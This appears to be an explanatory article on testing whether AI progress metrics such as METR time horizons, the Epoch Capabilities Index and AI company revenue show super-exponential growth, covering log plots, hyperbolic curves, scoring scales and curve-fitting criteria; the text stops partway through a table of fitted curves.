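# Do AI metrics show a hockey-stick trend, and how can one test for it?

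## What a hockey-stick claim says

A hockey-stick chart is a line chart that runs nearly flat for most of its length, then turns steeply upward, like the shaft and blade of a hockey stick. People use the phrase about artificial intelligence when they think progress is speeding up. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR plots each model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported in April 2026 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months and were by then doubling every three to four. It also reported that Wall Street investors and AI researchers were studying the chart for signs that the boom was accelerating or tapering off.

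People make the same claim about several kinds of metric. Capability scores rate models on tests, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four it examined. For code, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that, across 718 firms, AI tools raised coding productivity but only part of the gain reached software output. Counts of papers and solved problems track research. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that public discovery of software vulnerabilities has accelerated sharply, that of mathematical results somewhat, and that of optimisations not dramatically. For revenue, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculated that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold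 by August 2026. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) found no sign of the boom in productivity statistics, which compare an economy's output with the work that went into it.

### Growth rate and doubling time

Each of these series is a quantity x that changes with time t. Its growth rate g is its proportional increase per unit of time, (1/x)·dx/dt. That expression is also the derivative of the natural logarithm of x, so

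g = d(ln x)/dt.

If g stays constant, x grows as x₀·e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting value. It doubles when e^(gt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives two everyday examples in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*: a bank balance that grows 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23. A seven-month doubling time means much faster growth, at 9.9% a month, or a 3.3-fold increase every year. A doubling time of 3.5 months means a nearly 11-fold increase every year.

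Growth is exponential when the relative growth rate g is constant and super-exponential when g rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) instead defines superexponential growth as a positive third derivative of capability with respect to time. Ordinary exponential growth also meets that definition, because every derivative of a growing exponential is positive. Orban notes that doubling times shrink only if g rises, so the definition based on g is the better one to use.

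### Why a plain exponential looks like a hockey stick

Steady exponential growth has a flat shaft and a steep blade when plotted on a linear axis. The blog post *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* demonstrates this with an invented series that multiplies by 1.5 every year from 1900 to 2100. Plotted from 1900 to 1920, the series looks flat for a decade and seems to take off after 1915. Plotted from 1920 to 1940, it looks flat until about 1930 and seems to take off after 1935. Every later 20-year window has the same shape, although the growth rate never changes.

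If a quantity grows exponentially at rate g, its value at a time s before the last date plotted is e^(−gs) of its final value. It therefore reaches a tenth of its final value at s = ln 10 / g, which is 3.3 doubling times before that date. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, this is 23 months. On a linear axis, such a quantity will always appear to have taken off about two years before the end of the chart, even though its growth rate is constant.

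Where an exponential curve appears to bend depends on the range of the chart's axes. Halving the maximum of the vertical axis moves the apparent take-off one doubling time earlier. The invented series looks almost straight when plotted over two years, but when plotted from 2020 to 2100 it looks flat until the 2090s. *J curve*, a set of teaching notes from Portland State University, illustrates this with a population of 10,000 that grows at a constant 0.22% a year. It reaches 5.4 billion after 6,000 years, and a linear plot of it resembles the textbook picture of a population explosion.

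A logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, removes the effect. Since ln x = ln x₀ + gt, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line with slope g, whatever dates are plotted. An upward curve on this axis means the growth rate is rising. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) applied this check to two thousand years of population estimates and found strong upward curvature.

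Even on a log plot, a bend can be easy to miss. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies "looks pretty linear" on such a plot, yet it grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026. The slope of the log plot therefore rose by about four-fifths. Calculating the growth rate for each period is safer than judging the line by sight.

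### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that a metric "has gone hockey stick" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Growth rate | Shape on a log plot |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | Constant | One straight line |
| One-off jump in level | The same before and after | Two parallel lines, the later one higher |
| Break to a new steady rate | Constant, then a higher constant | Two straight lines, the later one steeper |
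| Continuing acceleration | Keeps rising | A curve that bends upward throughout |

Only the last is super-exponential growth in the full sense, but a jump or a break to a faster rate will make the growth rate averaged over the whole period appear to have risen.

Suppose a quantity doubles every seven months and one new technique multiplies it by four overnight. That is two doublings, so the series is now 14 months ahead of its old schedule, and it stays 14 months ahead if it goes back to doubling every seven months. If the doubling time instead falls to 3.5 months and stays there, the series gains seven months on the old schedule every seven months. If the doubling time keeps falling, the lead grows faster still.

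Real data can mix these patterns. The best description of Epoch AI's three accelerating metrics was a jump combined with a break. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI added that several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a break to a new rate, with a 90% acceleration in its combined index of benchmark scores in April 2024. Neither finding shows that progress is still accelerating.

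### Growth toward a finite date

The extreme form of acceleration is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity itself:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε),

where k and ε are positive constants. Dividing by x gives g = k·x^ε. If ε were zero, g would be the constant k and growth would be exponential. With ε above zero, every increase in x speeds up the next one.

To solve the equation, collect the x terms on one side, x^(−1−ε) dx = k dt, and integrate from the starting value x₀ at time zero. This gives x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε) = εkt, and so

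x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − εkt)^(−1/ε).

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, x is infinite, and that happens at

t* = 1 / (ε·k·x₀^ε) = 1 / (ε·g₀),

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The reason is easiest to see in the doubling times. Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, so the durations form a geometric series with a finite sum. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes a tenth less time than its predecessor, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. As Johansen and Sornette point out, any positive ε is enough, however small. A smaller ε only puts the date further off.

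Not all super-exponential growth ends this way. Felten observes that a literal singularity, a point where the quantity becomes infinite, requires doubling times to shrink to zero. They must also shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, for example, doubling times shrink toward zero, but x remains finite at every date.

People propose a feedback loop as the mechanism for AI. If better AI speeds up AI research, the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached, as in the equation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) identifies this recursive self-improvement as the one factor that could in principle make growth super-exponential. It also considers the opposing possibility that each equal step in capability needs exponentially more computing power, in which case exponential growth in computing power would yield only linear progress.

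Human population is the classic test of a hyperbolic curve. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 24 historical population estimates, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve was meant seriously, and *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives its implied doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

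The formula's projections were fairly accurate for three decades and began to fail only around 1993. But the population growth rate had already peaked in 1970, at 2.1% a year by Johansen and Sornette's figures. Total population therefore kept matching the curve for about twenty years after the formula's central assumption, an ever-rising growth rate, had stopped being true. People were choosing to have fewer children, which the equation did not account for.

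Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, revisited the case with newer data by plotting 1/x over time. For ε = 1, this plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the blow-up date. The inverse of world population followed such a line from about 1800 to 2000, which would have reached zero in 2030, but then departed from it. Johansen and Sornette's estimates had ranged from about 2052 to 2078, depending on the form of the curve. A fitted blow-up date is therefore unstable, and is best read as a time by which the present pattern must have ended.

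Many series yield no such date. The tongue-in-cheek post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fitted hyperbolas to five AI metrics and found a finite date for only one, the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Straight lines fitted the other four better, including a benchmark score and the number of tokens (chunks of text) that a dollar buys.

### Two series that start alike

Two series that both start at 100 can illustrate how soon acceleration would become noticeable. Series A doubles every seven months. Series B also takes seven months to double the first time, but its next three doublings take six, five and four months.

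| Month | Series A | Series B | Lead of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 7 | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| 13 | 362 | 400 | 10% |
| 18 | 594 | 800 | 35% |
| 22 | 883 | 1,600 | 81% |

By month 13, B's growth rate has already risen from 9.9% to 11.6% a month, but B is only about 10% ahead. Nine months later, it is about 80% ahead.

A gap of a tenth is visible only if the data are exact enough. A trend line is a simple curve that an analyst fits through the points, usually a straight line on a log plot. A residual is the distance from a point to that line. Measurement noise is the part of the residual that comes from imperfect measuring, such as a small set of test tasks or a lucky run. It can be large. In Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

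If we assume series B grows at a steady rate and fit one straight line to the logarithms of its five points, the line has a doubling time of about 5.6 months, and no point lies more than 15% away from it. If each measurement could be wrong by 20%, nobody could rule out steady growth from these points, even though the doubling time has nearly halved. The order of the residuals suggests acceleration, because the first and last points lie above the line and the middle three lie below it, whereas pure noise would scatter them without a pattern. But with only five points, chance can easily produce the same order.

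In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's chart more than its latest point, because the newest estimates are especially noisy. That is sensible advice about the level, but it makes recent acceleration hard to detect, since the evidence for it has to come from those same points.

### What the shape does to a forecast

At month 22, series B has doubled in the past four months. Forecasts from its five data points depend on how its doubling time changes next. If the doubling time stays at four months, the series will grow 64-fold over the next two years. If it returns to seven months, the series will grow about 11-fold. If it keeps shrinking by a month each time, to three, two and one, the series will reach 12,800 at month 28, where the pattern ends because the next doubling time would be zero.

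*METR time horizons now 10x year* sets out three possible paths for METR's time horizon: the original seven-month doubling, the newer 3.5-month doubling, and a return to seven-month doubling by the end of 2026. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold on the first path and about 116-fold on the second.

Extrapolating AI trends can produce large errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such projections with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success. Extrapolations of METR's measure predicted task lengths 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumed accelerating progress, predicted lengths more than 110 times too long for both. The assumed shape of the curve doesn't explain the whole gap, because part of it reflects the difference between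 tidy test tasks and messy office work.

Often the data do not settle the shape of the trend, so forecasters choose it on theoretical grounds. In reply to Hilton's critique in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, one forecasting team said it had included a super-exponential option mainly for conceptual reasons, not because of the measurements so far. Its original forecast had given that option the same weight as plain exponential growth.

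## Choosing the measure and its scale

A growth rate makes sense only for a quantity with a real zero, such as dollars or hours, where 200 is twice as much as 100. A percentage on a test has a zero but also a ceiling, and an index may have an arbitrary zero. Converting such scores to a different scale can create or remove a bend in the curve.

### One steady improvement, several curves

Suppose a company's models improve by the same amount every period, and the company gives each one the same benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The logistic function

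σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

converts an ability x, which can be any number, into a score p between 0 and 1. Run backwards, it gives x = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success, which statisticians call the logit. One extra logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. If ability rises by one logit per period, the scores are:

| Period | Logit | Score | Gain in points | Tasks per failure |
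|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% | | 1.02 |
| 2 | −3 | 5% | 3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 1.14 |
| 4 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 21 |
| 9 | 4 | 98% | 3 | 56 |

Ability rose by the same amount in every period. Yet in period 5 the chart seems to show a take-off, because each gain so far has been larger than the last, and by period 9 it seems to show progress running out.

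A logarithmic axis exposes a false bend in revenue or population, but it does not help here, because steady progress can look like a slowdown or an acceleration depending on the measure. The growth rate of the score is 1 − p times the speed at which the logit rises, so it falls from the first period onward and the log plot bends downward. The last column expresses the same results as the average number of tasks attempted per failure, 1/(1 − p). The growth rate of that number is p times the speed of the logit, so it keeps rising and the log plot bends upward, which by the usual definition is super-exponential growth.

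Converting real scores to logits removes the distortion only if the tasks are spread evenly over the range of difficulty, which they may not be. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points on it might mean that mathematical ability had improved faster, or that a model had learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. One has to examine the problems to tell which happened.

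### The mirage dispute

The same issue arose in an earlier argument about AI progress. Researchers had reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which smaller models lacked and which seemed to appear suddenly above a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule produced many of these jumps.

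Their main example was exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability q, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability q^10. As q rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a long flat stretch followed by a leap. When the researchers rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement looked smooth.

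That did not explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted scores against a model's error in predicting text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a threshold, even under a scoring rule that gave partial credit. A smoother measure is also not always more useful, since someone who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with nine of ten digits right. The dispute was about how scores change with model size, not with time, and most of its examples are now old. But one can still test a hockey-stick chart by rescoring the same results under another reasonable rule and seeing whether the bend remains.

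### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

A single benchmark is informative only while models score somewhere in its middle range, which often lasts a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join many benchmarks into one long series, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is

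score(m, b) = σ(a_b · (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models' ability nears and passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. A large rise on ARC-AGI can therefore reflect the same gain in ability as a modest rise on WeirdML.

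If two benchmarks have some models in common, we can compare models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 0.1, so that one logit equals 10 points of ability. An old model scores 27% on P and a middle model scores 73%. These scores are two logits apart, so the middle model is 20 points ahead. On Q, the middle model scores 27% and a new model scores 50%. These scores are one logit apart, so the new model is 10 points ahead of the middle model and 30 points ahead of the old one.

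In practice the slopes are unknown too, and an analyst needs scores from several models on each pair of tests to estimate them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They then fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores. The fit uses no release dates or computing power figures, so the method doesn't force ability to rise in a straight line over time.

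The equation doesn't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every C and D, or doubling them all while halving every slope, changes no predicted score. Epoch AI fixes the scale with two anchor models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. Different anchors would stretch or shift the whole chart, but they could not create a bend, because they would change the trend's slope before and after any date by the same factor. They would change percentage increases, so "the ECI rose 10%" has no useful meaning.

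Epoch AI has since replaced the original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026) presented this as a better-justified estimate of uncertainty in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new procedure cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so it replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of replacement values matters on a logit scale, where 99.9% becomes 6.9 and 99.99% becomes 9.2. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on this choice.

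Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which it introduced with Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and models connect the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with ECI scores. It considers the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

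The same effect can occur in the ECI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' general scores with their scores on software or mathematics benchmarks alone. Adding several hard coding tests to the index would probably raise Claude's general score without any change in the model.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To calculate one, METR first times people on the tasks it gives the AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the influence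 of one very slow attempt, and uses estimates for tasks without a reliable time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, which range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours.

Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)),

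where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit chooses h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β).

If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Because the two horizons can differ tenfold for the same model, a chart must use only one of them.

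A model's horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

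The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

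Such choices matter to a claim of acceleration when they affect some models more than others. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, and the doubling time would be unchanged. But METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and generally affect older models less. A 35% cut is about six-tenths of a doubling, or more than four months of progress at one doubling every seven months. Moving the newest point that far could make a short recent bend appear or vanish. The choice of tasks creates even more uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

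### Why a straight line can match an exponential

METR's formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with ln h in place of ability and ln t in place of difficulty. The ECI therefore behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, so if ability rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially.

Ho and colleagues tested the connection on models that had both scores and obtained

time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58),

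with C on their original scale, before Epoch AI introduced the anchors. Ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on that scale, which multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. That is a doubling roughly every four months. For the present scale, Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb from the launch of the index: five ECI points were worth about one doubling of METR's horizon.

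By that rule, the seven-point confidence interval around Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score covers about 1.4 doublings of time horizon, or a factor of 2.6. The interval looks narrow on the ECI chart but would look wide on METR's time-horizon chart.

A straight ECI chart and a steeply curving chart of time horizons can show the same trend. Plotting the horizon on a log axis makes the two comparable. An upward bend in either chart then means that the time horizon is growing faster than exponentially.

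### The case that capability has no natural axis

People who agree about the conversion can still disagree about which chart shows how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither chart does. Measuring speed requires an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount, as degrees Celsius do. AI test scores mostly show only which system is better, not by how much. If one student answers six out of ten mathematics questions correctly and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't mean she is 50% better.

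Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this equality comes from assuming a logistic curve. Under that curve, going from 27% to 50% is one unit and going from 27% to 88% is three, on every benchmark, after adjusting for slope. If benchmarks may have curves of different shapes, the scores still rank the models but don't determine the distances between them. Any rescaling that kept the order would then be allowed, including one that turned a straight line into a bent one.

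Hours have a true zero, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to them. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress. Lewis suggests that human working time grows exponentially as tasks become harder, in which case exponential growth in time horizons would correspond to roughly linear growth in ability. METR's raw results are consistent with this, since each extra six percentage points of tasks completed goes with about one doubling of the horizon.

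This affects the main evidence for acceleration, which is that both the ECI and METR's time horizons start rising faster in 2024. Lewis argues that the two measures may share a flaw, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models well. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. METR's collection also combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the short tasks and move on to the long ones.

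That join might matter because of the arithmetic behind the mirage dispute. If a long task is a chain of ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises success on the whole task from 35% to 60%. A steady improvement therefore separates models more on long tasks than on short ones. METR fits one slope to each model across all tasks, so it does not correct for this difference.

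Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML, the one measure of the four in Epoch AI's study that did not accelerate, has a shallow slope, as the theory would predict, but it is only one case. The ECI also estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so steeper tests alone need not distort it. And a real speed-up caused by reasoning models would have come at the same time. The acceleration may still be real, but two indices with similar tests should count as less than two independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, according to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three data points.

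### What supports the indices

Models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, and *General capability* accepts in its comments that this partly supports the idea of a "more capable" model. Lewis also finds that replacing ECI scores with simple ranks hardly changes the results, with a correlation of about 0.97. The exact curve that Epoch AI assumes for all benchmarks therefore has little effect on the broad trend, though it may affect the distance between two neighbouring models.

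Prediction is a harder test than agreement. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and used it to predict the horizons of the other 40%. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Combining tests evidently captured something that single tests missed. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found an even closer fit with the AECI, above 99%, and used it to forecast a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so its current tasks are too short to test that forecast.

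These successes show that the indices are informative. They do not prove that a one-point gain means the same improvement everywhere on the scale, because two scales with the same distortion can predict each other well. That may not matter to a forecaster, since a straight line on the ECI is useful as long as it keeps predicting later scores.

Measures in real units avoid part of the problem. Revenue has the same growth rate in dollars as in cents, and a doubling means twice as much money whether the company is large or small. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad measures for this reason. But they respond late and also reflect prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, so accelerating revenue is not enough to show that model progress is accelerating.

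### Four questions for the vertical axis

1. What is the unit? Hours, dollars and counts have growth rates and doubling times. For an index with an arbitrary zero, such as the ECI, compare the slope in one period with the slope in another. For percentages, try logits as well as the raw scores.

2. Where are the bounds? Guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can hold even a perfect model below 100%. Longer scales have limits too: METR marks time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks.

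3. What does one more unit mean? Look at what a model can do after the gain that it could not do before, and whether an equal gain lower on the scale was worth as much. A bend that depends on one scoring rule or one group of similar tasks is weak evidence of acceleration.

4. Who can influence it? Developers can train for well-known benchmarks and publish their best results, which is why Epoch AI also runs its own tests. Whoever builds an index chooses what goes into it. Public tasks deserve a separate check: without them, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about twelve hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model was simply strong at a few of them.

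## Fitting rival curves and comparing their forecasts

After choosing a measure and a scale, an analyst can test for acceleration by fitting rival curves to the early part of a series and comparing how well they predict the rest. Epoch AI did this for four AI metrics in April 2026. An invented series of six scores shows why a close fit is not enough.

### A line and a quadratic through six scores

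Suppose the best model's score on an index, measured every six months, is 0, 7, 15, 22, 31 and 41, and that steady progress would be a straight line. The gains are 7, 8, 7, 9 and 10 points, which looks like a mild speed-up.

Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals. If t is the number of half-years since the first score, the best line and the best quadratic are

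line: y = −0.95 + 8.11t

quadratic: y = 0.18 + 6.42t + 0.34t²

| Half-year | Score | Line | Residual | Quadratic | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 7 | 7.2 | −0.2 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 15 | 15.3 | −0.3 | 14.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 22 | 23.4 | −1.4 | 22.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 31 | 31.5 | −0.5 | 31.3 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 41 | 39.6 | 1.4 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| 7 (forecast) | | 55.8 | | 61.7 | |

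The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared residual, is 0.92 points for the line and 0.37 for the quadratic. The two curves differ by at most 1.2 points on the six dates, but one year after the last score, the line forecasts about 56 and the quadratic about 62. After two years the gap is 13 points.

Suppose each score has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The t² coefficient of 0.34 then has a standard error of 0.33, and a truly linear series would show at least this much upward curvature about 15% of the time. The quadratic's forecast for one year ahead has a standard error of about 6 points, so the line's forecast of 56 is well within its margin of error. Lowering only the first and last scores by 2 points each would make the best-fitting quadratic bend very slightly downward.

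If the measurement error were only half a point, the same curvature would be about four standard errors from zero, which would be strong evidence of acceleration. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of the error, and six data points are too few to estimate that reliably from the residuals. The estimate has to come from another source, such as repeated runs of the same model.

### Penalties for extra parameters

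A quadratic whose t² coefficient is zero is a line, so the best quadratic can never fit the same points worse than the best line. Adding parameters allows a closer fit. A fifth-degree polynomial has six parameters and passes exactly through all six scores, but its forecast for one year later is −14.

Comparing curves only on the data used to fit them tends to favor the curve with more parameters. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted a model with separate components for base and reasoning ability to METR's time horizons, with a smaller error than METR's exponential curve. The paper concedes that the comparison is not rigorous, because its own model has more parameters.

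Two common formulas charge a curve for each parameter. For a least-squares fit with n points, k parameters and a sum of squared residuals RSS, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

plus a constant that is the same for every curve. Lower values are better. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC once there are eight or more points, because ln 8 is just above 2.

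For the six scores, the AIC is 3.0 for the line and −6.0 for the quadratic, and the BIC is 2.6 and −6.7. Both favour the quadratic. But AIC is an approximation for large samples. The standard small-sample correction counts the noise level as another parameter and adds 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1). This raises the line's AIC to 17 and the quadratic's to 36, which favours the line.

Epoch AI used both AIC and BIC on 17 record ECI scores in the analysis that put a break in April 2024. The better fit of two joined lines lowered the AIC by 9.2 compared with a single line, but their two extra parameters raised it by 4. The net reduction of 5.2 gives an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or 13.5 to 1, in favour of the break. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily, which reduced the ratio to 5.7 to 1.

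These ratios overstate the evidence because successive records are not independent. A model enters a record-setting series only by beating every earlier model. If a lucky run gives one model too high a score, that model is more likely to set a record, and its score then keeps slightly better models out of the series until a clearly better one beats it. The same error therefore contributes to both a jump in the chart and the gap that follows.

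Errors can also affect several points at once. When METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that restrains extreme estimates, the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The newest points had all been too high, which can look like an upward bend. AIC and BIC cannot detect such shared errors because they treat each point as separate evidence.

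### Errors on a raw scale and on a log scale

Curves are also comparable only if the analyst measures their errors on the same scale. Suppose a curve predicts a time horizon of 15 minutes for a model whose true horizon is 10 minutes, and 11 hours for a model whose true horizon is 10 hours. In minutes, the second error is 12 times as large as the first, so it counts 144 times as much after squaring. In logarithms, the first error is larger, because the first prediction is 50% too high and the second is only 10% too high. The first error then counts about 18 times as much after squaring.

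*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* fitted a hyperbola to METR's time horizons and reported a mean squared error a third of an exponential's. A reader, gjm, found that the code had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, which put the exponential at a disadvantage when the post compared errors on the raw scale.

When gjm fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola 0.141. The post's author checked the calculation, agreed and added a correction. The hyperbola's blow-up date also depended on an exponent the author chose. Exponents from 1 to 5 gave dates from November 2025 to December 2027, and the first three of those five dates have already passed.

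Log errors usually suit time horizons and revenue better than raw errors, because uncertainty in those quantities is roughly proportional to their size. A fit to raw values depends mostly on the last few points, which in METR's data are also the least certain.

### Epoch AI's four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's study used four metrics:

- The ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that extends the series back to March 2022.
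- The natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
- A Combined Math Index, built from results on individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI built the last two with the same kind of model as the ECI, which estimates ability and difficulty together. It put the mathematics index on the ECI's scale by using the same two anchor models. For WeirdML V2 it first corrected each task's accuracy for guessing and for a ceiling below 100%:

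corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum score − guessing rate),

with negative results set to zero. If guessing gives 20% and the best possible score is 90%, a raw score of 55% becomes 50%.

It then fitted eight curves to each metric. In the formulas, y is the metric, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | How the slope changes |
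|---|---|---|
| Global line | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | y = a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | Differs between the two groups, as may the level |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Changes at most once |
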